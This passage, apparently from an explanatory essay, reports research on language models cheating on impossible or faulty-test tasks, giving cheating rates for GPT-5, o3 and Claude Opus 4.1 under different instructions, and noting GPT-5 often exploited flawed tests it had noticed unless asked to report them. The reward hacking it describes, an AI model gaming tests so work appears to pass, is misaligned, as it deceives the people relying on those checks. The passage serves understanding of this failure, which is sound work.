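Language models are closer to the kind of system the reply describes, and Zhong and colleagues' results suggest that they can recognise a faulty evaluator. On one set of impossible tasks, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under loose instructions, but only 1% of the time when told to stop and explain if the tests contradicted the specification. The same change reduced cheating by o3, another OpenAI model, from over 85% to 33%. On the realistic software tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and flag the problem for a person cut its rate from 54% to 9%, though this option helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.

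Noticing the problem was not enough, since GPT-5 usually exploited the faulty tests unless the prompt clearly asked it to report them. Testing a plan first is useful when a system's predictions might be wrong, but it doesn't help when the predictions are right and the reward is wrong. An agent that tested parking the car on the ramp would find that average speed went up, as it had predicted.
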